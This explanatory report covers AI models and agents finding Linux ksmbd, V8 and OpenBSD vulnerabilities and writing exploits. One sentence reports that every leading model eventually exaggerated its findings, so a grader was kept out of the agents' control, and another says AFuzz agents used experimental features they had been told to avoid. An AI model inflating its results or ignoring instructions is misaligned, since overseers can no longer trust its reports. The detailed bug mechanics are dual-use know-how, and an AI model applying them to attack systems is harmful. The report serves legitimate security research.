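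Many kernel objects have no single owner because several threads use them and any of them may finish last. These objects usually store a reference count, which is the number of current holders. Minyard and Hellstrom set out the rules in *Adding reference counters (krefs) to kernel objects*. The count starts at 1. Code adds 1 before it keeps a copy of the pointer or passes it to another thread, and subtracts 1 when it has finished with the object. Whichever thread brings the count to zero frees the object.

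The order of these steps matters. Suppose a function passes a pointer to a new thread and only then adds 1 to the object's reference count. The new thread may finish first, bring the count from 1 to 0 and free the object, so that the function adds 1 to a count in freed memory. The mistake has no effect on most runs, which makes it hard to find by testing.

A reference count also protects only the object that contains it. ksmbd counted the references to each session, which represents a client's login, but not the references to the user record that the session pointed to. A worker could therefore handle the session's reference count correctly and still access freed memory through the session's pointer to the user record.

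### A known bug as a test

Heelan tested o3 on CVE-2025-37778, a bug he had found while searching ksmbd by hand. If a client with a valid session authenticated again through Kerberos, an authentication system common in company networks, ksmbd freed the session's user record. The code seemed to assume that authentication would then supply a new record, or that nothing would use the old one if authentication failed. Neither assumption was safe, so the session could keep a pointer to freed memory.

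To find this bug, the model had to work out how a session could already be valid at that point, which paths left the old pointer in place, and which other code used it. Heelan thought this was difficult but not extremely so, and that he could explain the code to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to know how well o3 would work inside an automatic bug finder, so he selected the code by a rule that such a system could follow. He included the function that sets up a session, the functions it calls to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. This was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the prompt, he explained what ksmbd does, asked for use-after-free bugs, and urged the model to report no bugs rather than false ones. Heelan, who compared the prompt to a prayer, had not tested whether it helped.

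In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times, concluded 66 times that there was no bug, and produced 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, possibly because some runs contained more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none, but Heelan gives no count of their false reports. He describes o3's result as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7's, but with so few successes, the difference between 8 and 3 could be due to chance.

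A success rate of 8% is still useful because a user can run the model many times. If each run independently finds the bug with probability *p*, at least one of *n* runs finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.08, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug. Someone would then have to read about three correct reports and ten false ones.

### How o3 found CVE-2025-37899

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. In another 100 runs, it found the Kerberos bug only once. At that rate, finding it with 95% probability would take 299 runs. But one of the other reports described a bug that Heelan did not know about, in the code that logs a user off.

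SMB 3.0 and later let a client attach several connections to one session, so different workers may handle that session's requests at the same time. Each worker takes a reference to the session, which keeps the session in memory until the worker finishes. While handling a request, the worker reads the user record through the session, but nothing keeps that record in memory.

When a logoff arrived on one connection, the worker handling it waited for the other requests on that connection to finish, then freed the user record and cleared the session's pointer to it. But it did not wait for requests on the session's other connections, so a worker on one of those could use the record after the logoff had freed it. If that worker read the pointer after the logoff had cleared it, the worker would follow a null pointer and probably crash the kernel.

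To see the mistake in the logoff function, a reader has to know that a session can have several connections and that the record the function frees has no reference count. Read by itself, the function looks safe, since it waits, frees the record and clears the pointer. o3's report connected these facts and described both possible outcomes. The official description, NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail*, gives the same basic cause, that another thread may still be using the record.

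The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's work. To fix the Kerberos bug, he had proposed clearing the pointer immediately after freeing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. Heelan had exploited this property of SMB in an earlier ksmbd bug, but had not thought of it here. He went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug and found that o3 had recommended the same inadequate fix in some and explained in others why it would not work. He admits that he might not have read the reports closely enough to notice the better fix, because so many were false.

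As far as Heelan knew, this was the first public account of a language model finding a bug of this kind. Unlike Big Sleep, o3 had no code browser, debugger or other tools. But Heelan helped it considerably by choosing the program, selecting the code and asking for one type of bug. The new bug also involved the same user record as the one he was testing for. He estimated that there was about one correct report for every 50 incorrect ones, so an expert still had to recognise the correct one.

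### How the allocator affects the damage

o3 predicted that the logoff bug could let an attacker run code in the kernel. Whether a use-after-free really allows this depends largely on what the allocator does with the freed memory.

Linux's default allocator for small objects is SLUB. It takes one or more pages of memory, usually 4 kilobytes each, and divides them into slots of equal size. This group of slots is called a slab, and slot sizes vary between slabs. For example, a request for 50 bytes might get a 64-byte slot, and the slots on either side would hold other objects of similar size.

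Oracle's guide to SLUB in version 5.19 of the kernel explains that each free slot stores the address of the next free one. When the kernel frees an object, SLUB normally puts its slot at the front of a list, so a request for that size is likely to reuse it very soon.

In the 64-byte example, an overflow of up to 14 bytes would stay within the slot's unused space and might do no harm, while a longer one would reach the neighbouring object. The effect of a use-after-free depends on when the access happens. If the slot is still free, most of the old data may be intact, and the program may keep running normally. If a new object has taken the slot, a ksmbd worker might treat part of that object as a user's ID number.

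The result can also depend on which processor frees the object. SLUB gives each processor its own list of free slots so that processors rarely have to wait for each other. In Linux 5.19, if one processor frees an object from a slab that another is using, the slot goes onto a separate list, and the next request may not reuse it. According to a comment in the Linux 7.0 source code, each processor now has two arrays of objects, called sheaves, which handle most requests. So a correct prediction about one version of Linux may be wrong for another.

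Testing can also change the behaviour. KASAN delays the reuse of freed slots, so a test with it doesn't show what a freed slot would contain on an ordinary machine.

### Searching for memory layouts by trial

To judge how serious an overflow is, a researcher may need to know whether an important object can end up directly after the block that overflows. The researcher can't choose where the allocator puts objects and can only influence it by making the program request or free memory. In 2018, experts usually solved this problem by hand, studying the allocator's code and inspecting its lists while the program ran.

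Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2018), in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation*, automated the search without using any knowledge of how the allocator works. They argued that a formal model of an allocator would take a lot of work to build and might apply to only one version of it. The smallest allocator they tested had 350 lines of code, but others had thousands or tens of thousands. Techniques such as symbolic execution often fail on allocators because of their complex data structures and loops with no fixed number of iterations.

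Their system, SHRIKE, searched for layouts in the interpreter for PHP, a programming language used mainly for websites. It collected short pieces of PHP code and recorded what memory each requested or freed. It then combined pieces at random into a program, ran it and measured the distance between the two objects. If the distance was wrong, SHRIKE discarded the program and tried another. Unlike a coverage-guided fuzzer, it did not build on its more promising attempts.

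This crude method can work because many different programs solve the same problem. Only the relative position of the two objects matters, and the order in which a program creates or fills gaps in memory usually makes no difference.

SHRIKE solved 21 of 30 problems, each of which paired one of three real PHP vulnerabilities with one of ten types of object. Successful searches averaged 720,000 attempts and just under ten minutes, with 40 processes running in parallel. The main obstacle was noise, the extra memory requests that a piece of code makes as a side effect. SHRIKE solved all 15 problems without noise but only 6 of the 15 with it. Eight of its nine failures involved the same vulnerability, in which the overflowing block was a small size that PHP uses constantly.

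Heelan and colleagues also tested random search on artificial problems, with up to 500,000 attempts at each. Without noise, it solved at least 99% of the problems on two allocators that do not separate small objects by size, and 72% on tcmalloc, which separates them as SLUB does. Adding noise, in the form of one unwanted request before and after the first object, reduced the success rate to about 50% on all three allocators. The tests assumed that the allocator contained no randomness and that the searcher knew the initial state of memory, which is often untrue of attacks over a network.

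### The QuickJS experiment

A language model can use information that SHRIKE ignored. It can read source code, predict where the allocator will place the next object and check the prediction in a debugger. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) tested how well agents could turn a memory error into a working exploit, which usually requires controlling the memory layout.

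He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An earlier agent of his, also based on Opus 4.5, had found the vulnerability, so there was no public exploit to copy. The experiment had six scenarios with different goals, protections and restrictions. Some restrictions made it harder to rely on a fixed memory layout, for example by requiring the agent to assume that the heap's starting state was unknown.

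The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, although Heelan gave the hardest scenario only to GPT-5.2. An automatic check confirmed each success by testing whether the interpreter had done something it normally can't do, such as starting another program.

Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most tasks took less than an hour. On the hardest task, GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so he put the true cost at nearly $150.

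QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser. Heelan estimates that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex, and he did not claim that the results would carry over to them. Anthropic later compared its models' exploits on Firefox. The agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do, and combined them in new ways, but they found no new general way to defeat the protections.

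### Understanding and repeated trial

Heelan attributes the agents' progress to "reading source code, debugging and trial and error", but he does not measure how much each contributed or say how much of the reading concerned the allocator.

The agents probably did not rely on blind search alone. SHRIKE needed an average of 720,000 attempts. With that many attempts, a budget of 30 million tokens would give an agent about 42 tokens for each, too few to write a program and study the result. The agent would have had to choose its attempts far more carefully or write a script to make them. The comparison is rough because the two experiments involved different programs and goals.

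Still, as the tasks became harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by using more tokens on repeated attempts, until he reached the limit of his budget. He cites a similar report from OpenAI that Aardvark, its project for finding vulnerabilities, found more and better bugs when it used more tokens. But extra attempts are useful only if the model can interpret a failure and choose a sensible next step. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* contrasts agents that can do this with the typical use of models in 2025, when people asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and usually got reports that no one could reproduce.

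The o3 study is clearer evidence of reasoning because o3 received no feedback. Its correct report had to come from the source code and whatever it had learned in training. However, the report required only general knowledge of the allocator. o3 predicted that another object might reuse the freed slot, but not which object or when.

A stronger test would use an allocator with unfamiliar rules, so that agents could not rely on published techniques, and compare agents with and without a debugger. Heelan reports no such test. The result would matter for crash triage because a model that can predict an allocator's behaviour could judge a bug's severity from the source code, while one that depends on experiments needs a running copy of the right system.

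### Later finds in ksmbd

By April 2026, Carlini had used Claude to find five confirmed bugs in the Linux kernel, according to InfoQ (2026). Two of them were in ksmbd, and one of these closely resembles o3's find. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux* describes another race between a logoff on one connection and a request on another. Each client's link to a shared folder has a reference-counted record that points to the folder's settings. The logoff released the settings before checking whether another request was still using the record. The fix releases them only when the last user of the record has finished. Ten months after Heelan published o3's discovery, the logoff code still waited for requests on only one connection, which had caused this bug with a different object.

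Claude found the bug by reading the code. Anthropic lists it as not yet reproduced on a running system, but Linux's developers accepted a fix 13 days after the report. Claude rated the severity high, but Red Hat rated it moderate because an attacker has no meaningful control over the data that ksmbd reads after freeing it. Red Hat therefore expects a crash at worst.

The other bug was in how ksmbd handled the maximum message size proposed by a client. ksmbd took the smaller of that size and its own limit, but it compared them as signed numbers, so a large enough value counted as negative and was chosen. ksmbd then treated this value as the length of a buffer that was only 1,420 bytes long, so a message could overflow it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) says that an attacker did not need to log in, whereas Red Hat says that they did and rates the bug as low severity.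 Anthropic's record also says that a proof of concept was sent to the kernel's developers, but it lists the bug as not reproduced.

Teams of agents have found simpler ksmbd bugs with much smaller models. CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433 are out-of-bounds writes that can occur when one request contains several operations. The reply to one operation may nearly fill a buffer, and ksmbd did not properly check how much room was left for the next. A modified version of the open 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 found both after a couple of days of searching with a separate verifier. GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster with the same scaffold. The scaffold's designer had to keep the grader outside the agents' control because every leading model eventually exaggerated its findings.

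The Hacker News' *Two CVSS 9.0 Linux KSMBD RCE Flaws Disclosed on Public Mailing Lists* (2026) reported that an AI scanner from the security company Trend Micro had found two more vulnerabilities in ksmbd, both rated 9.0 out of 10. Neither had a fix in the main version of Linux by October 22. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative had sent the reports to public mailing lists without patches, and a senior kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, complained about similar reports from the same batch. Since May, however, the kernel's security documentation had advised people to treat any bug found by AI as already public and to send it to the relevant developers' list.

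## Reasoning about a JIT compiler in Chrome's V8 engine

A JIT compiler often generates the dangerous instructions only when it translates a script from a web page, whereas ksmbd's source code is the code that will run. To find a JIT bug by reasoning, a person or an agent has to work out what the compiler will infer about a script, whether that inference can be wrong, and what happens if it is.

Park and Yun (2026) gave this task to language models in *Agentic Fuzzing*. Their system, AFuzz, starts from old V8 bugs and looks for the same mistakes elsewhere in the engine. It found 40 bugs in about a month. Big Sleep had already found one of these mistakes in one of V8's compilers, and AFuzz found it repeated in another.

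### How V8 runs a script

V8 first turns a script into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and runs it in an interpreter called Ignition. The interpreter starts quickly but runs slowly, so V8 translates functions that run often into machine code. It has three compilers for this, and each takes longer to run than the last but produces faster code. Sparkplug compiles almost instantly. Maglev, which Google added in 2023, takes about ten times as long as Sparkplug, and TurboFan takes about ten times as long as Maglev, according to V8's *Maglev*.

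Maglev and TurboFan produce fast code mainly by relying on how the script has behaved so far. While a function runs in a slower tier, V8 records the types of the values and the shapes of the objects it handles. A shape describes which properties an object has and where each is stored. If a function reads the property *x* of an object that has always had the same shape, Maglev generates a check that the shape hasn't changed, followed by a read from a fixed position. When the check fails, V8 deoptimises the function: it rebuilds the interpreter's variables from the processor's registers and the stack, then continues in the interpreter.

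After checking an object's shape once, Maglev can skip later checks as long as nothing could have changed it. V8 monitors some facts for the compiler. For example, if compiled code treats a global variable as constant and the script later changes it, V8 discards the code. Other facts expire while the code runs. The compiler can skip some bookkeeping for a new object, but only until the next memory request, when the garbage collector may move the object. (The garbage collector reclaims memory that the script no longer uses.)

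### Programs as graphs

The optimising compilers represent a function as a graph. In a control-flow graph, each node is a block of instructions that always run in order, and the edges are the possible jumps between blocks. Where several paths meet, a variable's value may depend on the path taken. The compiler inserts a Phi node there, which has one input for each incoming path and selects the value from the path taken.

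TurboFan originally used a different design, Sea of Nodes. Each node is a single operation, and the edges record only which operations depend on others, so the compiler can reorder operations that don't depend on each other. But some operations have to stay in order even though neither uses the other's result. If a script writes to the first element of an array and then reads element *a*, the write has to come first because *a* might be 0. TurboFan records this order with extra edges, which V8's developers had to maintain by hand. V8's *Land ahoy* reports that they connected the wrong edges in one function and did not notice for months.

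Since about 2022, V8's developers have been replacing Sea of Nodes with Turboshaft, a control-flow graph. Turboshaft also handles WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Maglev has its own graph, so two parts of V8 can contain the same mistake in code that looks quite different.

### From a false assumption to a memory error

*State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a typical case in TurboFan. The compiler inferred an object's layout and kept that inference even after an operation changed the layout through a different reference to the same object. The resulting machine code treated the object as if it still had its old layout, an error called type confusion. If such code mistakes a number for a pointer, for example, a script that sets the number may also control which memory the code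 accesses.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Flaws Cascade*, classified 241 vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024 in four JavaScript engines. Mishandled types caused 32% of them, mishandled data structures 29%, and errors in the optimisation algorithms 19%. In 66 cases, or 27%, the engine did something wrong without crashing. In another 29, it stopped at an internal check, usually an assertion in a debug build, and about two-thirds of these could become memory errors in release builds. The sample included only severe or bounty-winning bugs, so it doesn't show how common silent errors are among all engine bugs.

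### How JavaScript fuzzers look for these bugs

Fuzzilli is a coverage-guided fuzzer that builds and mutates programs in its own intermediate language rather than changing a script's raw text. It then converts the programs to valid JavaScript.

A differential fuzzer looks for errors that cause no crash by running the same script in two ways and comparing the results. It can compare V8's interpreter with V8's compiled code, which should give the same answer, or compare V8 with another browser's engine. Comparing engines produces many false alarms because the language standard allows them to differ in some ways. For example, when a script reads the source text of a certain kind of function, Safari's engine includes the function's name and V8 doesn't, and both are correct.

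*SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) reports that a simple comparison of engines found over 10,000 differences in two days on 50 processor cores. The paper's system gives each difference to agents that isolate the responsible code, look up the relevant rule in the standard and test their conclusion. On past cases, it recognised 84% of the real bugs, with a false-positive rate of 18%. It also found eight new bugs.

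A better oracle can't detect a bug if the fuzzer never generates a script that triggers it, and edge coverage may not guide the fuzzer to that script. Wong and colleagues studied 35 V8 vulnerabilities with working exploits. In 31 of them, one part of the engine set up a condition that another part broke or relied on. In CVE-2022-1134, for example, V8 checked one object, saved a fast way to read its property, and later used that shortcut on an incompatible object. A dangerous run could cover exactly the same edges as a safe one.

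Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours and found no bugs. They take this as confirmation that conventional fuzzing rarely finds V8's remaining bugs. The result is weak evidence for that claim, since Google was still finding V8 vulnerabilities in 2026 with its own, far larger Fuzzilli runs.

### AFuzz's four agents

An ordinary fuzzer starts from sample files, but AFuzz starts from bug reports. This is variant analysis, as in Big Sleep's search of SQLite, applied to a large collection of known bugs. Park and Yun gathered 3,146 V8 security bugs from Chromium's issue tracker to use as seeds. Four agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, work on each seed in turn:

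1. The Analyzer reads the bug report, the fix and the affected code, then explains step by step how the bug works.
2. The Investigator searches V8 for other places where the same assumption might fail. For each one it writes a scenario, which gives the location, the suspected mistake and a possible route to it from a script.
3. The Scenario Analyzer writes test scripts and revises them until V8 crashes, fails an assertion or returns a result that the standard forbids. If nothing works, it reports what it tried.
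4. The Validator reruns the successful tests and checks whether the evidence supports the claim and whether an ordinary web page could cause the problem.

Much of the remaining engineering addresses recurring agent failures. Agents tended to read only the newest entries in V8's change history, so Park and Yun gave them a version in random order. Some agents lost track of their work and repeated steps after the software condensed a long conversation. AFuzz therefore warns each agent as its six-hour limit approaches and stops it after twelve hours.

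Similar seeds often lead to the same idea, so AFuzz keeps a record of earlier scenarios, which Park and Yun call scenario coverage. Before testing a new scenario, AFuzz checks this record for others within 20 lines of the same place in the same file. If it finds any, a cheaper model compares the hypotheses and rejects the new one if it repeats an old one. For example, AFuzz rejected a scenario that would have reached a known Turboshaft mistake by a new route, through exception handling, because it would only have found the same bug again.

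AFuzz also tries to process dissimilar seeds first. It converts each Analyzer report into an embedding of length 1 and measures the similarity between each pair of seeds. At each step, it adds the seed that gives the selected set's similarity matrix the largest determinant. For two seeds with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.19 when *s* = 0.9 and 0.99 when *s* = 0.1. For a larger set, the determinant is close to zero if any seed's embedding is nearly a linear combination of the others.

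### From Maglev to Turboshaft

One of the seeds was CVE-2025-10892, an integer overflow in Maglev. Maglev packs several facts about each graph node into 64 bits, with 16 bits for the number of inputs, so the largest number of inputs it can record is 65,535. A generator is a JavaScript function that can pause and resume. When it is about to pause, V8 saves all its local variables. Maglev represents this with a single node that has an input for each variable and at least two more. A generator with 65,534 variables therefore needs at least 65,536 inputs, which is one too many. Big Sleep reported the bug on September 10, 2025, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-10892*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10892* (2025) lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10.

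The Analyzer identified the general mistake as storing a count in a field that was too small, with only a debug assertion to guard against overflow. The Investigator looked for similar fields in the rest of Maglev and then in V8's other compilers. It found that Turboshaft also stores the number of inputs in 16 bits, again with only a debug assertion. It then traced how Turboshaft builds Phi nodes and found no other check.

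To overflow the field, a Phi node needed more than 65,535 incoming paths. The Investigator suggested a WebAssembly instruction that jumps to one of many destinations listed in a table. Each entry that leads to a given point adds one input to the Phi node there. V8 limits a table to 65,520 entries, slightly too few for an overflow. The Scenario Analyzer found this limit in the source code and used two tables of 33,000 entries on opposite sides of a condition, all leading to the same point. The node therefore had 66,000 inputs. A 16-bit field wraps round at 65,536, so it stored

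66,000 − 65,536 = 464.

Later stages of the compiler would then treat a node with 66,000 inputs as if it had 464, and could access memory out of bounds. Here the compiler itself misuses memory, whereas in the TurboFan case the compiler only produced incorrect machine code.

The test ran without visible problems on a release build, but the assertion failed on a debug build. This proved that the count had overflowed, but not that an attacker could exploit the overflow. Chrome's notice, archived by Aix-Marseille Université, credits Park with reporting the bug on February 3, 2026. The bug, CVE-2026-2649, is also rated 8.8 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2649* (2026), and Google paid an $11,000 bounty for it.

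A tool that matches code patterns would probably have missed the connection, because Maglev packs the count into a larger number and Turboshaft keeps it in its own field. Mutating the original test would not have helped either, since that test was in JavaScript and the new bug needed WebAssembly. The agents had to describe the mistake in general terms and work out how a script could cause it elsewhere.

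Big Sleep did not report the Turboshaft bug in the nearly five months after its own discovery. A Chrome notice reproduced by FreeBSD credits it with another bug reported on October 7, so it was still searching V8 during that time. But Google has not said whether it asked Big Sleep to look for this mistake in Turboshaft, so the case doesn't show that AFuzz is the better tool.

### What AFuzz found and what it cost

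AFuzz ran for about a month in total between February and April 2026 and processed about 750 of the 3,146 seeds. Of its 40 bugs, three were duplicates of existing reports. V8's developers had fixed 28 by the time the paper appeared. Four bugs earned a total of $35,000 in bounties, and two of those received CVEs. The seed CVE-2025-10892 also led to a second integer overflow, which earned $5,000, so this one seed accounted for almost half the bounty money.

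Most of the 40 bugs were much less serious. Some made V8 deviate from the language standard without any obvious danger. At least six affected only V8's support for RISC-V, LoongArch or MIPS processors, which few Chrome users have. Another six required experimental features that users would have to switch on. The agents had been instructed to avoid these features but sometimes used them anyway.

One of the harmless-looking bugs was an arithmetic mistake. To speed up a loop, Turboshaft may unroll it, which means copying its body so that the processor makes fewer jumps. It first simulates the loop to count the repetitions. The simulation ignored the order of the numbers in a subtraction, so it calculated *i* − 3 where the script had 3 − *i*. In AFuzz's test, *i* alternates between 2 and 1, and the function should return 5. The compiler calculated that the loop would end early, and the compiled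 function returned 2. Comparing the results of the interpreter and the compiled code would have exposed this error, but only if a fuzzer had first generated a suitable loop.

Park and Yun don't give the total cost of the search. In their later tests, a seed cost about $19 on average at medium reasoning effort and about $28 at high. At those rates, 750 seeds would cost roughly $14,000 to $21,000. This is less than the bounties, but it leaves out the servers and the time people spent checking every report.

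AFuzz also used V8's old bugs to search for bugs in other browsers' engines. With 100 seeds for each engine, it found five bugs in Firefox's SpiderMonkey, including one duplicate, and 14 in Safari's JavaScriptCore. In one V8 bug from 2021, a cache read a property from the wrong object. AFuzz found the same error in a JavaScriptCore cache that was built differently, and the developers fixed it.

The search did not find every vulnerability in V8. Two Chrome updates in October 2026 fixed six more, all rated high severity, according to Chrome Releases. Google reported two, and Xinyang Ge reported the other four. One of Ge's four is credited to "Xinyang Ge (Anthropic), assisted by Claude".

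### Which parts of AFuzz helped

The old bugs helped most. Park and Yun removed the Analyzer and the seeds, then let the other agents search V8 for any bugs. Given about $1,000 at each of three effort levels, this version found two bugs in total, while the full system found nine. At high effort, a search without a seed cost about $500, compared with $25 for a search with one, because the Investigator had to survey the code for ideas. The ideas from searches without seeds also overlapped more.

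The choice of diverse seeds is harder to justify. With a budget of $1,000, 99% of the scenarios from diverse seeds were new, compared with 90% from randomly ordered seeds and 83% when the newest seeds came first. But over 100 seeds, diverse selection found three bugs, while random selection found six and newest-first selection found two. Diverse selection saved at most 70 cents per seed compared with random order, while the preliminary analysis cost $1.60 for every seed, including those still unused when the budget ran out.

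Park and Yun also tested whether the work needed four agents. One alternative merged the Investigator and the Scenario Analyzer, and another gave the whole task to a single agent. These are the results at high effort:

| Design | Bugs from 100 seeds | Cost of 100 seeds | Bugs for about $1,000 | Known bugs found again, of 21 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four agents | 9 | $2,846 | 3 | 15 |
| Three agents | 3 | $1,583 | 3 | 8 |
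| One agent | 8 | $1,189 | 8 | 13 |

The last column shows how many of 21 known bugs each design found at least once in five attempts when the seeds that had led to those bugs were rerun.

The single agent did almost as well as the four-agent pipeline at less than half the cost. It had the same detailed instructions, apart from the division into stages, and it often made its own task list and started helper agents. Park and Yun recommend the pipeline when seeds are scarce and a single agent when the budget is tight. They had thousands of unused seeds, so by that advice a single agent would have suited their main search better. However, the bug counts are too small to be sure of this. At low effort, the single agent found nothing in 100 seeds, while the pipeline found four bugs.

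Even the best design found a given known bug in only 30% of attempts, so a seed that produces nothing on the first try may still be worth running again. A thorough search of all 3,146 seeds therefore costs more than a single pass.

The method also depends on detailed public bug reports, which V8 has many of. Microsoft publishes only short descriptions of Windows bugs, so Park and Yun had to write seeds by hand before AFuzz could search the Windows kernel, where it found several vulnerabilities. They also warn that the design reflects what worked with the models of the time. The two open models they tried did poorly. Gemma 4 found no bugs from 100 seeds, partly because it kept making malformed requests to its tools, and GLM-5.1 found one bug from 27.

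### Using a model to improve Fuzzilli

Wong and colleagues leave the search to Fuzzilli and use a model to improve its feedback. Their system, StateLens, presented in September 2026, is meant for bugs that depend on the engine's internal state rather than on which lines run. An agent based on GPT-5.1 reads the engine's comments, assertions, design documents and old bug reports to learn which conditions matter, then adds probes that record those conditions without changing them to the source code. Fuzzilli keeps scripts that produce a new combination of recorded values, even if they reach no new edge.

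The probes reduced the number of tests Fuzzilli could run on V8 by 5.5%. StateLens therefore starts with edge coverage alone and switches to the probes after 100 rounds without a new edge.

One V8 bug shows why recording unusual events inside the engine can help a fuzzer. Compiled code on one thread contained the memory address of a string. The garbage collector, running on another thread, moved the string, but the compiler did not register the move, so the code used the old address. One probe recorded the type and memory region of each object that the compiler built into its code. Another recorded the kind of garbage collection and the reason for it. Fuzzilli kept scripts that caused an unusual event at either probe, and further mutation eventually produced a script that caused both events.

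Over three months, StateLens found 68 bugs in six JavaScript engines, including 25 in V8. At least 35 of the 68 had security implications. Wong's team also ran StateLens and unmodified Fuzzilli on the same engines for 72 hours, five times each. StateLens found 39 different bugs and Fuzzilli found 23. Since StateLens is Fuzzilli with added feedback, this comparison isolates the effect of the probes much better than AFuzz's brief Fuzzilli run. Edge coverage of V8 was nearly the same, at 15.9% against 15.3%, so the extra bugs probably came from testing the same code under more conditions. Removing 90% of the probes reduced the number of V8 bugs found from 14 to 9.

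Adding the probes to V8 cost $13.75, less than AFuzz spent on an average seed at medium effort. But the total costs aren't comparable, because Wong's team repeated this step for new versions and didn't report the cost of the processors that ran the fuzzer for months.

StateLens relies on failures that Fuzzilli can reproduce, and Wong's team reports no false positives. It could miss a silent error like the one in loop unrolling, whereas AFuzz can compare a result with the language standard. StateLens also depends on Fuzzilli to generate the right script, while AFuzz's agents calculated that they needed two tables of 33,000 entries.

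Wong and colleagues also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search QuickJS directly. It reported one real bug, which StateLens had already found, and several false ones. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches but have not yet tested this.

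## Decades-old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview only a program and a request to find a vulnerability in it, whereas AFuzz gave each of its agents an old bug to start from. The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for many websites and apps.

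Anthropic used both bugs as examples in *Project Glasswing* (2026) when it limited the model to selected organisations. Critics, including Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD, replied that models already on sale could have found the same bugs with a good enough scaffold.

### One agent per file

Carlini and colleagues ran the model in Claude Code with the same small scaffold they used for earlier models: an isolated container, a one-paragraph prompt, one agent per file and a final agent to check the reports.

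To decide which files to search first, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities would get a 5.

The final agent filtered out bugs that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody. It was another copy of the model that had written the report, so it was not an independent check.

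This scaffold is much simpler than FuzzingBrain V2's, which suggests that finding the bugs depended mostly on the model's ability. But ranking the files and paying for hundreds of attempts also help, and a user who asks a chatbot about one file does neither.

### Two contradictory comparisons in OpenBSD

The OpenBSD bug is in the kernel's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes that one computer sends to another. The receiver acknowledges the bytes that arrive, and the sender resends any that are not acknowledged. Originally, the receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run of bytes from the start, so one lost packet could cause the sender to resend everything after it. An extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiver also report ranges that arrived after a gap.

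OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, which it calls holes. Suppose it has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the other computer has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new range arrives, the kernel shrinks or deletes any holes that the range overlaps. If the range starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list for the gap in between.

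This code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of a range was within the data it had sent, but did not check the start. That was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. Second, it attached each new hole to the last one on the list without checking whether the list was empty. If a range deleted the only hole and also made the kernel add a new one, the kernel would write through a null pointer and crash.

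It seems impossible for one range to both delete the hole and add a new one, because it would have to start at or below the start of the hole and also above the highest acknowledged byte, which is higher than the hole. A comment in the code even stated that the pointer to the last hole was not null.

OpenBSD's method of comparing sequence numbers resolves the contradiction. TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits, so they wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion. An ordinary comparison would then put new bytes before old ones. To decide whether *a* is below *b*, OpenBSD calculates *a* − *b* as a signed 32-bit number and checks whether the result is negative. This gives the right answer as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in a real connection.

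The same method is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, so any result above 127 wraps round to a negative number. To compare 250 with 5, the computer calculates 250 − 5 = 245, which wraps to −11. Because the result is negative, the computer treats 250 as below 5, which is correct if the count has recently passed 255 and restarted from 0.

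Now suppose that the only hole starts at 10, the highest acknowledged byte is 12, and a range arrives that starts at 138:

- **Is 138 below 10?** 138 − 10 = 128, which wraps to −128. The result is negative, so the answer is yes, and the kernel deletes the hole.
- **Is 12 below 138?** 12 − 138 = −126. The result is negative, so the answer is again yes, and the kernel tries to add a new hole.

138 is exactly halfway round the 256 possible values from 10, so subtracting them no longer shows which comes first. Only 138, 139 and 140 pass both tests. In the real code, the equivalent values are about 2³¹ away from the data in transit. A genuine receiver would never send one, but an attacker could, because the kernel did not check the start of the range. The attacker could then repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP.

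OpenBSD (2026) published the fix on March 25, two weeks before Anthropic announced the bug. The kernel now ignores any range that starts below the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement. It also checks that a last hole exists before it attaches another.

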